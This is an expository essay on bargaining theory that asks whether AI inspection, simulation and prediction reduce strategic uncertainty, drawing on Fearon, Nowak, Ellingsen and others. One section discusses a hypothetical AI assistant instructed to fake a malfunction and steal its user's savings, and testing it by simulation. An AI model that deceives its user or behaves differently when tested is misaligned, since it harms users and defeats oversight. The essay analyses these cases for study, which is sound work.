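# Can AI reduce uncertainty about a rival's strategy in bargaining, or does it add reasons to hide it?

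## Why bargaining fails, and what it means to know a rival's strategy

In bargaining, two sides who could both gain from an agreement try to settle its terms. Buyers and sellers bargain over prices, unions and employers over wages, and states over territory. Bargaining often fails, leading to a strike or a war, even when some deal would leave both sides better off. Economists and political scientists trace many of these failures to uncertainty. Neither side knows for sure what the other would accept, what it can do or how it will respond to an offer, and each may gain by keeping the other uncertain.

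AI could make a rival's strategy easier to learn, or give the rival more reason to hide it. An AI system might predict what a rival will do from its record. If the rival is an AI system, the other side might read its code or run a copy of it beforehand. AI might also help to check claims that people now have to take on trust. But a side that expects others to work out its strategy has more reason to bluff, keep secrets or commit itself early, and AI capabilities give it something else to hide. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to have new means of transparency and commitment. But they blame bargaining failures on the bargainers' incentives, and so warn that "general advances in AI may not solve such problems by default".

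Better information can even leave a player worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which this happens because an informed AI can verifiably disclose its information. The AI would do better to promise in advance to stay silent, but the promise would not be credible because the AI would have a reason to disclose the information once it had it.

### A dispute with nothing hidden

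Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B wins it otherwise, but each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, and B 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These are their reservation prices, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no deal. B needs at least 0.3, so A can get at most 0.7, and both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. The surplus, their total gain from agreeing, is the 0.2 they would together lose by fighting.

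Their strategies determine where in that range they end up. A strategy is a full plan of what a player will do in each situation it may face, including how it answers each offer. Suppose A and B each name a share at the same moment, and fight if the shares add up to more than 1. If A asks for 0.6 and B for 0.4, neither can gain by changing its own plan alone, because asking for more starts a fight and asking for less gives value away. A set of strategies with this property is an equilibrium. Asking for 0.55 and 0.45 is also an equilibrium, as is asking for 0.65 and 0.35. If A expects the 0.65/0.35 split and B expects the 0.55/0.45 split, A asks for 0.65 and B asks for 0.45, so they fight even though neither has hidden anything.

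A could try to settle the matter by committing itself in advance to a course of action. If A has bound itself to refuse anything below 0.69, and B knows it, B does best to keep 0.31 rather than fight for 0.3. Merely announcing the demand would not be enough, because if B offered 0.6, A would still rather take it than fight for 0.5. The commitment must be credible, meaning that B has good reason to believe it, and B must learn of it in time. The outcome therefore depends heavily on observability, written p, which is the probability that a player learns its partner's strategy before acting. If both sides commit to high demands, they fight.

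### One side hides its strength

Now suppose A is one of two types. With probability s it is strong and would win a fight with probability 0.8. Otherwise it is weak and would win with probability 0.6, as before. Only A knows its type, so its strength is private information. B makes one offer. A fights if it expects to do better that way, and otherwise accepts.

A strong A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting and turns down anything less. A weak A still settles for 0.5. B therefore has two offers worth considering, 0.5 and 0.7.

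| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | A accepts, B keeps 0.5 | A fights, B expects 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.4s |

B does better with the low offer when 0.5 − 0.4s is more than 0.3, or when s is below 0.5. Compared with the safe offer, the low offer gains B 0.2 if A is weak and loses B 0.2 if A is strong, so B gambles whenever A is more likely to be weak. Fights then occur with probability s. At s = 0.3, for instance, B expects 0.38 from gambling and 0.3 from playing safe, and three in ten disputes end in a fight. B is more careful when fighting does more damage. If each side loses c by fighting, B gambles only when s is below 0.1/(0.1 + c), which is about 0.91 when c is 0.01 and 0.25 when c is 0.3.

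B makes no error in any of this. It knows the odds and takes the risk because the risk pays.

A strong A can't get a better offer just by saying that it is strong, because a weak A would say so too. If B believed the claim, a weak A would get 0.7 instead of 0.5, so it has an incentive to misrepresent its strength (to give a false impression by lying, bluffing or selective silence). Both types therefore make the same claim, B learns nothing from it, and the offer stays at 0.5.

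### Fearon's argument

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) built a general account of war on this logic. War is puzzling because it is costly, so rational leaders ought to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. If A wins with probability w, and war costs the two sides a and b, then both sides do better under any division that gives A between w − a and w + b than they do by fighting. This assumes that the prize is divisible and that leaders have no taste for gambling, which are fairly weak assumptions.

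Ignorance alone does not solve the puzzle. Two states that disagree about who would win could share what they know, and a state unsure of its rival's will to fight could ask. What needs explaining, as Fearon put it, is "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure". The answer is that states want a good deal as well as a peaceful one. They exaggerate their strength to win concessions, and at other times they conceal it so as not to expose their plans or appear the aggressor. Fearon also proved a version of the point about empty claims. When an announcement costs nothing to make, the state on the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays where it was. (The proof leaves aside cases in which that state picks its demand at random.)

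In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The war of 1904 between Japan and Russia shows why a state might hide its strategy. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to persuade the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

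A state can back its words with costly actions, such as buying new weapons or mobilising troops. A rival learns from such actions only if a weaker state would not want to copy them, and actions that meet this condition tend to carry a real risk of war. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the milder example of a student's grades, which are credible evidence of aptitude because they are hard to earn.

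Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them, where those values can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises it or someone is forced to take part. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best procedure yields a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25.

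In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) applied the same mathematics to war and found that it matters which fact a side hides. If states hide only their costs of fighting, and everyone knows the odds of winning, an arbitrator can propose a division that matches those odds, and no state would do better by fighting, whatever its costs. If states hide their strength, a procedure can guarantee peace only if the two sides' costs of fighting add up to at least a certain threshold. In the example above, the threshold is 0.2(1 − s) and the costs add up to 0.2, so a mediator who fixed A's share at 0.7 would prevent every fight. Fights happen in that example because B is free to choose its offer and tries for more. If fighting had cost each side only 0.05, no procedure could have ruled out a fight for s below one half. A procedure that guarantees peace must also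 give strong and weak types the same expected settlement, so a state can profit from hidden strength only where there is some risk of war.

Some wars would happen even with perfect information. Fearon's other main mechanism is the commitment problem, in which both sides see a good deal but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. In the model, the prize yields its benefit again in every period, and A's chance of winning rises from w₁ now to w₂ from the next period on. A would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing holds it to the promise. B attacks at once if δw₂ − w₁ > b(1 − δ)², where b is B's cost of fighting and δ is the weight a side gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ at 0.9 and b at 0.1, a rise from 0.6 to 0.67 is enough to make B attack, even if A offers B the whole prize in the first period. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible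 things are really commitment problems as well.

Fearon used historical cases only to suggest that both mechanisms are plausible. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objected that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a single war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, B makes the same offer every time, and whether a fight follows depends on which type of A it faces. The theory is therefore about how often bargaining fails. Testing whether AI makes failure rarer will require looking at many bargains, because a single war or peaceful settlement provides very little evidence.

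### Three things a side may not know

A side that is uncertain about a rival may not know the rival's strategy, the facts of its situation, or whether its commitments bind. Reducing one of these uncertainties may not reduce the others.

Even when both sides know all the facts, such as costs, strength and willingness to fight, there can still be strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing which strategy the other side has chosen. This was the case when A asked for 0.65 and B for 0.45. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) formally models players who have perfect information but don't know what the other will do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* likewise assumes that there is no private information and that commitments are credible, but still allows uncertainty about whether the other program has committed itself unconditionally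 to certain demands.

B can also know A's strategy without being able to predict A's next move. In the example with hidden strength, B may know that A will accept 0.7 or more if strong and 0.5 or more if weak. B still cannot tell whether A will accept 0.5, because B does not know whether A is strong. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) makes the same observation about players who act on private signals. So an AI that gave B only A's decision rule would leave the rate of fighting at s. An AI that could tell B how this particular A would respond to an offer of 0.5 would also reveal whether A is strong. This is one reason a side might resist forecasts of its behaviour.

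Doubt about a rival's commitments is a separate kind of uncertainty. B may know that A has declared it will refuse anything under 0.69, but not whether A will stick to that when the offer comes. B may also be unsure whether A will honour a deal next year. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the devices that advanced AI systems might use to bind themselves, on the ground that being able to do so credibly changes the whole game.

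### Three ways AI could bear on them

One is prediction, which means estimating from a rival's past conduct and circumstances what it will accept or how it will respond. This bears on facts and strategies, but a forecast that A will keep a promise does not bind A to keep it. AI may also make rivals harder to predict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can count military equipment and give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity, but outsiders can hardly tell which algorithms run inside. Hardware can be used to bluff too. Soviet aircraft reportedly flew over military parades, circled back beyond the horizon and flew over again to make the fleet look larger. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is about conflict between people and AI systems, not between human rivals. It predicts that information failures will be especially likely there, because AI capabilities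 are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

Inspection and simulation apply when the rival, or its agent, is a program. Inspection means reading the program; simulation means running a copy of it to learn what it will do. Both examine strategy directly and may show whether a commitment is really built in. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, notes that earlier theory showed how mutually transparent agents can escape several failures of cooperation, but neglected private information. In practice, as *Freeing Thucydides* concedes, a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its responses, do not by themselves reveal how it will behave, and every method of checking needs checking in turn. The paper argues that an agreement needs only enough verification, not perfect verification. That seems right, but how much is enough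 depends on what a side stands to gain by cheating, and in the example a weak A gains 0.2 out of a prize of 1.

Finally, verification means checking a claim without having to trust whoever makes it. It can apply to both facts and commitments, and it directly addresses Fearon's problem because proof lets a rival distinguish a strong A from a weak A that is bluffing. The main obstacle is that proof often reveals more than what needs to be proved. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes cryptographic systems that let the owner of information release it for one narrow purpose and keep the rest private. *Don't Bet the Future* expresses hope for monitoring regimes that would let states confirm the limits on each other's weapons without seeing sensitive details. Such a method could have helped Japan in 1904, when it could not prove the quality of its army without revealing its plan of attack.

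## Models of the probability that a player knows its partner's strategy

Formal models usually represent knowledge of a rival's strategy by a single number, the observability p, which is the probability that a player learns its partner's strategy. Otherwise, the player has to rely on what people in the partner's position usually do. AI that made rivals' strategies easier to identify would raise p, but whether this would help depends on the game. Two examples with invented numbers illustrate this.

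### Holding out for a fair offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of 100 and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so suppose that proposers usually offer 10. A responder who accepts anything then gets 10. Another responder has committed itself to refusing anything under 40. A proposer who knows this offers 40, because keeping 60 is better than getting nothing. A proposer who doesn't know it offers the usual 10, which the responder rejects. If p is the probability that the proposer knows the responder's strategy, the committed responder earns 40p on average, which is more than 10 when p is above 1/4.

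Just above that threshold, insisting is profitable but very wasteful. At p = 0.3, a responder who insists earns an average of 12 instead of 10, but seven in ten of its talks fail. The waste lasts only while uninformed proposers keep offering 10. Once more than a third of responders insist, an uninformed proposer does better to offer everyone 40 and keep a sure 60 than to offer 10 and keep 90 only when the responder accepts. From then on no talks fail, and fair offers continue even if p falls below the 1/4 needed to start them. Insisting remains the better strategy at any p above zero, because a proposer who knows that a responder will accept anything still offers it only 10.

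In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) asked whether information about a partner's strategy could explain how people play. In experiments, most proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, and about half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent. In their evolutionary model, players do not calculate, and higher-earning strategies spread by imitation or inheritance. A simplified version allows only a high offer h and a low offer l, both less than half of the sum. "Reasonable" players offer l and accept l, "fair" players offer h and reject l, and a third type offers h but accepts l.

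When proposers know nothing about responders, the reasonable players always take over eventually. Fair and soft players do equally well among themselves, so the number of soft players drifts, and once there are enough of them the reasonable players gain by exploiting them. If high-offering proposers sometimes find out that a responder is soft, their average offer to soft responders falls by an amount a. However small a is, fair players then do better than soft ones, and the drift stops. The population ends up either all reasonable or all fair, depending on where it starts. If only those two types are present, the reasonable players win when their initial share is above 1 − h + a, which is 70 per cent when h is 0.4 and a is 0.1. If random changes keep disturbing the population, fair players win in the long run.

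Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could make any offer and set any minimum they would accept. A fraction w of the players heard about each accepted deal. A proposer made its usual offer unless it knew that the responder had once accepted less, in which case it offered that lower amount. When w was zero, offers and minimums both ended up close to zero, and as w rose they approached half of the total. Because these proposers learn only from past deals, the simulation is probably a better guide to AI forecasts of human rivals than a model in which a player sometimes sees its partner's whole strategy.

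The equal split depends on a restriction on strategies as well as on information. Nowak and colleagues allow only strategies whose minimum as responder is no higher than the share they keep as proposer. Without that restriction, a proposer who knows the responder's minimum exactly has to meet it, so the responder in effect makes the offer, and evolution leads to proposers giving away almost everything. The example with 40 does not rule out this outcome either, because a responder gains by insisting on 90 as soon as p is above 1/9.

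### Committing to an unfair demand

In the second example, both players name a share of 100 at the same time, as A and B did earlier, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100. One player can fix its demand at 70 beforehand. The other player asks for 30 if it sees this demand and 50 if it doesn't. If p is the probability that it sees the demand, demanding 70 earns 70p on average, while demanding 50 always earns 50. The equal split is therefore unstable when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

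Below the threshold, nobody demands 70 and no talks fail. Above it, talks fail whenever the responder fails to detect the demand, which happens with probability 1 − p. The failure rate jumps from zero to about 29 per cent as p passes 5/7, then declines to zero as p approaches 1. At p = 0.8, the tough player averages 56, the responder averages 24, and the remaining 20 is lost. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore cuts the responder's average income by more than half and lowers the two sides' combined income.

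A responder who kept meeting demands of 70 would eventually stop asking for 50. If it expects a tough demand in more than two out of five talks, asking for 30 yields more on average, even when it doesn't know its partner's strategy. Once responders do this, talks stop failing, but the unequal split becomes entrenched because the tough player gets 70 whatever p is. Anticipating tough demands can also end the equal split when p is below the threshold. At p = 0.5, for example, demanding 70 yields more than demanding 50 once more than three in seven uninformed responders ask for 30.

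So far only one player could commit to a demand. If both can, each chooses between fixing a demand of 70 and staying flexible. A flexible player accepts 30 when it sees that its partner has fixed a demand, and otherwise asks for 50. When p is above the threshold, the population settles where committing and staying flexible earn the same, with a share (7p − 5)/(10p − 5) of players committing.

| p | Share of players who commit | Share of talks that fail | Average payoff |
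|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10.4% | 44.8 |
| 0.9 | 32.5% | 15.0% | 42.5 |
| 1 | 40% | 16.0% | 42 |

Here failures increase with p all the way to perfect observability, because two committed players can't back down even when they can see what will happen. A flexible player who can't see its partner's strategy does best to ask for 50 as long as fewer than 40 per cent of players commit.

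Seeing more of its partner's strategy helps a player in any single encounter. Seeing a demand of 70 is worth 30 to the responder, and seeing that a responder will refuse 10 is worth 60 to the proposer. But because the player adjusts to what it sees, its partner can gain by being stubborn. A responder who visibly could not see demands would keep its 50. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, proved a general result of this kind for players who hold distorted beliefs about each other. Every two-player game has an equilibrium, in their sense, in which one player holds a fixed belief whatever the other does and plays the strategy it would most like to commit to, while its opponent sees accurately and adapts. They suggest that people make such beliefs credible by, for instance, relying on biased sources or following an ideology.

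In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) nevertheless found that evolution leads to an equal split when players can recognise each other's strategies (p = 1). The population contains obstinate players, who make the same demand of everyone, and responsive players, who take whatever an obstinate opponent leaves and split equally with each other. Obstinate players who demand half protect the equal split because they don't adapt, so anyone who demands more than half earns nothing from them.

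*How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) shows that the equal split is stable if more than half of the population obstinately demands half and everyone else is responsive. A player who demands nearly 100 gets it from every responsive opponent and gets nothing from the obstinate ones, so the player averages more than 50 only if most opponents are responsive. By the same reasoning, if responsive players notice a demand only with probability p, the high demand does better than an equal split only when p times the responsive share exceeds one half. If p is below one half, the equal split is stable even without obstinate players.

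The equal split also depends on both sides knowing the size of the surplus. Ellingsen found that when the size is uncertain enough, flexible players survive and attract greedy ones, so some bargains end in conflict.

Even with a known surplus, the equal split may not last. Responsive players and those who obstinately demand half earn the same against each other, so nothing keeps their proportions steady. If responsive players drift into the majority, greedy demands become profitable. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 players over 50,000 rounds, with players copying successful strategies and occasionally switching to a random one. With only obstinate strategies, the population quickly settled on demanding half. When they added the responsive strategy, the population went through repeated periods in which demands moved well away from half and talks failed. How far demands moved depended on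 details such as how often players reconsidered their strategies and how many others they could observe when choosing whom to copy. Ellingsen's result is therefore good evidence that an equal split can survive full recognition, but weaker evidence that it will.

### Cooperation among partly readable agents

Two sides that reach a deal still have to keep it. The usual model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

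The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argued that it can be rational to become a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with others of the same kind. A "straightforward maximiser" defects whenever it gains by doing so. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what they are like. Suppose each player gets c from mutual cooperation and d from mutual defection, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability m. With probability e, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and is exploited.

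If a share r of the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser gains rm(c − d) from successful cooperation and loses (1 − r)ed to exploiters, while a straightforward maximiser gains re(1 − d) by exploiting. Constraint pays if

m/e > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d/(r(c − d)).

With c at 2/3 and d at 1/3, the right-hand side is 1 + 1/r. Successful recognition must therefore be more than three times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as likely if only a tenth is. Because m and e affect the choice only through their ratio, a technology that raised both by half would not change it, even though constrained maximisers would recognise each other more often.

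Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the argument to allow for accidental exploitation but still found it defective as an account of strategic choice. It arguably works only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Among rational people, r would depend on what everyone chose, but Gauthier's condition takes r as given. This objection is weaker if dispositions spread by imitation, because then nobody needs to choose them rationally.

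Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya developed the imitation version in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). Players have different preferences, and each does what is best according to its own. Their material payoffs, which may have little to do with those preferences, determine which kinds of player multiply. A player sees its opponent's preferences with probability p and otherwise knows only how common each kind of player is. When p is 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other outcome would give both players more. When p is 0, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the underlying game, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

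Mutual defection is unstable at p = 1 because of what theorists call a secret handshake. A few newcomers cooperate when they recognise each other and defect against everyone else. They lose nothing against the incumbents and gain by cooperating with each other, so they spread.

Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extended the model to games between distinct groups, such as buyers and sellers. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is unstable at any positive p. To see how this can happen, suppose each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 and the victim gets 0. When two newcomers meet, each cooperates if it recognises the other. Sometimes only one does, and it gets 0 while the other gets 5, but on average they still earn 3p − p² more than by defecting,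 which is positive for every p above zero. The result depends on the payoffs. If the victim lost 4 instead of getting 0, the newcomers would do better than by defecting only when p is above 1/3.

Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that mutual defection is stable again when players receive almost uninformative signals, no matter how often the signals arrive. In the model of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, by contrast, a low p means that a player rarely sees anything, but what it sees is always right. A likely reason for the difference is that newcomers are rare, so a newcomer who misreads its opponents wastes a lot of cooperation on ordinary defectors. An AI system that gave a vague forecast of every rival would therefore not be equivalent to one that occasionally revealed a rival completely, even if both were equally accurate on average.

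These results bear more on cooperation than on how to divide its proceeds. In bargaining over a fixed sum, every split that uses up the whole sum is efficient. Tu and Juang proved that an efficient outcome of a two-player game is stable at every p if each side would strictly lose by changing its action alone. This result applies to a 70–30 split as well as an equal one.

### AI agents that can only cooperate

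*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) applies the same evolutionary method to people who send AI agents to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. A share x of people are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake and cooperate if they think the other side is likely enough to do the same. The rest are selfish, and nobody can tell the two types apart. Everyone chooses between an unconstrained AI and a "moral AI", which cannot defect. Each player then sees the other's choice of AI with probability p.

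In Ao and Wu's illustrative example, the material payoffs are the same 3, 1, 5 and 0 as above, and conditional cooperators get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate. Without AI agents, they can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. Below that share, everyone expects defection and defects. Moral AI allows cooperation to start at a lower share, because a conditional cooperator who sees it knows that cooperation is safe. Suppose x is the share of conditional cooperators and p is the probability that a player sees its partner's AI. The first person to adopt moral AI gets 6 on meeting a conditional cooperator who sees it and 0 otherwise, which averages 6px. With an unconstrained AI, the same person would get 1 for certain. For p above 1/3, adopting moral AI is therefore better when x is above 1/(6p). This threshold is a sixth of the population at p = 1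 and a third at p = 0.5.

But selfish people can also see moral AI, and they defect against it. In the model they earn more than conditional cooperators whenever anyone cooperates, so selfish people become more common until x falls to 1/(6p), where nobody wants moral AI any more and cooperation ends. Without AI, a population that starts with 40 per cent conditional cooperators would never cooperate, and the share would stay at 40 per cent. With moral AI it cooperates for a time, and the share falls to 33 per cent if p is 0.5 and to 17 per cent if p is 1. Higher observability makes commitment worthwhile even when conditional cooperators are scarce, so selfish people can profit from them for longer.

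Ao and Wu also consider a moral AI whose restriction sometimes fails, which has the opposite effect to poor observability. If the restriction fails a fifth of the time and p is 1, adoption continues until the share of conditional cooperators falls to a seventh, because others still trust the AI enough to cooperate with it and its user can occasionally defect.

The most important variation for bargaining lets people refuse to deal. If people can look at the other side's AI and walk away, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, adopts moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people then have no advantage, and conditional cooperators don't decline. Other equilibria still favour the selfish, and the model does not determine which will occur. Since most real bargainers can walk away, the basic model probably overstates the danger. The basic model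 also assumes that preferences change much more slowly than people's choice of AI, so even if conditional cooperators do decline, cooperation could last a long time first.

### Unclear offers and surprising ones

Bargaining can also fail because one side doesn't see clearly what the other has just done. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, gives the example of China building on contested islands in the South China Sea, where the United States has to decide whether to respond without knowing exactly how much China is claiming. In the model, a claimant takes part of a surplus worth 1, or tries to take more than all of it. The responder sees only a noisy signal of the claim and either accepts the claim or starts a conflict that leaves both with nothing.

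If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than 1, and accepting would be a mistake. The responder must therefore sometimes reject. In the best equilibrium for both sides, the claimant takes exactly 1 and the responder rejects whenever the claim looks larger than some cutoff. Each conflict is a pure waste, and it occurs even though both sides know each other's preferences and correctly expect each other's strategies. Wolitzky notes that none of Fearon's explanations for war seems to cover it. Announcing a smaller claim would not help, because the responder would have no reason to believe the claimant.

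In this model, more precise observation reduces conflict. If the responder sees the claim plus a normally distributed error, Wolitzky's condition for the cutoff implies that conflict occurs about 17 per cent of the time when the error has a standard deviation of 0.3, 4.5 per cent when it is 0.1, and 0.3 per cent when it is 0.01. The claimant takes the whole surplus at every level of noise, so the responder gains nothing from the reduction in conflict. If the two sides take turns making claims, each side does better when its rival sees its claims clearly but it sees its rival's claims poorly. Wolitzky's example is a firm with skilled lawyers, who write clear contracts, and a chief executive too busy to read counteroffers.

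It can also matter whether the claimant knows what the responder saw. When the same two sides meet repeatedly and both observe the signal, the responder can threaten to react to a certain reading. If it ever fails to react, both sides know that deterrence has collapsed. This threat can induce the claimant to leave the responder a share. If only the responder observes the signal, the threat doesn't work for a large class of strategies, and the claimant keeps taking everything. A shared monitoring system could therefore protect a responder better than a private one of equal quality.

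*Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty* (Friedenberg, 2019) models bargaining without even the noise. Two bargainers exchange offers, and both know all the payoffs and see every move. Both are sophisticated and interpret each other's moves as rational for as long as they can. Each is certain of what the other will do as long as talks go as expected, and is uncertain only about how the other would react to a surprise. This uncertainty alone can delay agreement, because a bargainer may hold back a good offer for fear that making it early would make the other side hope for even more later.

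Friedenberg's result shows why a strategy has to include responses to offers that nobody makes. An AI system that perfectly predicted a rival's ordinary conduct would not reduce this kind of delay, and past behaviour would contain little evidence about how the rival would respond to offers it had never received. Questioning a copy of the rival might provide that evidence.

### What a fixed p leaves out

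Almost all of these models take the quality of information as given. Tu and Juang, for example, describe p as an exogenous parameter that everyone knows. But the players in the examples would care about it. The player who demands 70 would advertise its demand, and its opponent would prefer to be visibly unable to see it. Where fair offers have become the custom, a responder who would accept anything gets 40 from a proposer who doesn't know this and 10 from one who does, so it has a strong reason to hide its strategy. Nobody in these models can hide a strategy or choose how readable to be, and nobody pays to learn one.

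No one can put on a false appearance either. Ao and Wu cite an argument from earlier evolutionary work that any successful signal of trustworthiness will attract imitators, who make it uninformative. Their moral AI avoids this problem because a selfish person who adopts it loses the ability to defect. But this assumes that an observer can tell whether an AI is actually restricted or only labeled that way. Ao and Wu mention that an existing protocol requires each AI agent to publish a card describing its provider and capabilities, but that the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave.

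Finally, models that use p leave out how one player comes to know another's strategy. This is hard to explain when each strategy depends on the other. A constrained maximiser cooperates if its opponent will, so when two of them meet, neither has a settled plan for the other to discover. Dawid and Dermietzel point out that Ellingsen relies on some kind of truthful communication between the players without describing how it works.

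## Models in which one agent can simulate or read the other

A human negotiator's strategy is hard to learn partly because each offer changes what the negotiator knows and expects, and there is no copy on which to test the offer first. But anyone who has an AI agent's code (for a language model, its weights and instructions) can copy the agent, erase its memory, run it in an invented situation and inspect its workings. A buyer could make a thousand offers to a copy of the seller's agent, including offers that would never come up in real talks, and record which ones it accepts.

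Game theorists have modelled access to another player's agent in two main ways. In simulation games, one player can give up some of its payoff to run the other's agent before dealing with it. In program games, each player submits a program that reads the other's program. Both describe how a player learns the other's strategy, which models with a fixed p leave out.

### Paying to simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant that would manage the money and make a $50,000 profit, which they would split equally. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Because Bobble would earn more by cheating once it had her savings, Alice keeps them in the bank, and neither side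 gains anything.

Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to test it. For $7,000, a programmer will run the AI in an isolated environment and tell her whether it will cheat. The AI either can't tell that it is being simulated or can't react to this. The table shows Alice's and Bobble's gains in each case, in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| Alice's choice | The AI is honest | The AI cheats |
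|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate, then trust only an honest AI | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Bobble can't always be honest in equilibrium, because Alice would then skip the simulation fee and trust blindly, and Bobble would do better to cheat. So both sides have to randomise, and each will do so only if its options earn the same on average. Let q be the probability that Bobble cheats. Trusting blindly earns Alice 25(1 − q) − 100q, or 25 − 125q. Simulating earns her 18(1 − q) − 7q, or 18 − 25q. These are equal when 100q = 7, so Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time.

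Honesty earns Bobble 25 whether or not Alice simulates. Cheating earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Both choices earn the same on average when Alice trusts blindly one time in six, so she simulates five times in six.

On average Bobble gains $25,000 and Alice gains $16,250. The remaining $8,750 of the surplus is lost. About two-thirds of that goes to the programmer's fees, and the rest is lost because deals fall through when Alice catches Bobble cheating. In the terms used earlier, observability is five in six, but here it results from Alice's choice.

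Simulation makes trust possible but does not guarantee it, because the old outcome can still occur. If Bobble cheats at least 72 per cent of the time, Alice does best to walk away without paying for a simulation. Bobble then has no reason to change, because Alice never hands over her money.

If the fee fell from $7,000 to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that is the rate needed to deter Bobble, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on the fee. But Bobble would cheat only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. How often Alice simulates depends on how much Bobble can gain by cheating. If cheating earned Bobble only $50,000, she would need to simulate only half the time.

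Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. As the cost of simulation changes, the simulator's strategy stays constant between a finite number of thresholds, while the simulated player's strategy changes steadily. Alice has a threshold at $20,000, above which she stops simulating and walks away. Cheaper tools for testing AI agents might therefore make the agents more honest without increasing the amount of testing.

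### Who gains from simulation

Alice and Bobble both gain because their only problem is that Alice can't trust Bobble, so both would be better off if Bobble could openly commit to a course of action. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in every game where such a commitment would help both players, apart from some with ties in the payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both than any they had before, as long as simulating takes little enough from the simulator's payoff.

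In a zero-sum game, by contrast, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Suppose two players each pick a number, and the second pays the first if the numbers match. A first player who can simulate the second will match every time.

Simulation can also benefit only the player being simulated. In the following game, one player chooses a row and the other a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

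| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. But if the row player always simulates the column player and responds to the predicted move, the column player should choose Right. The row player then does best with Up, so the column player gets 2 instead of 1 and the row player gets 1 instead of 2. Free simulation adds this outcome as a second equilibrium. If someone paid the row player to simulate, the original equilibrium would disappear.

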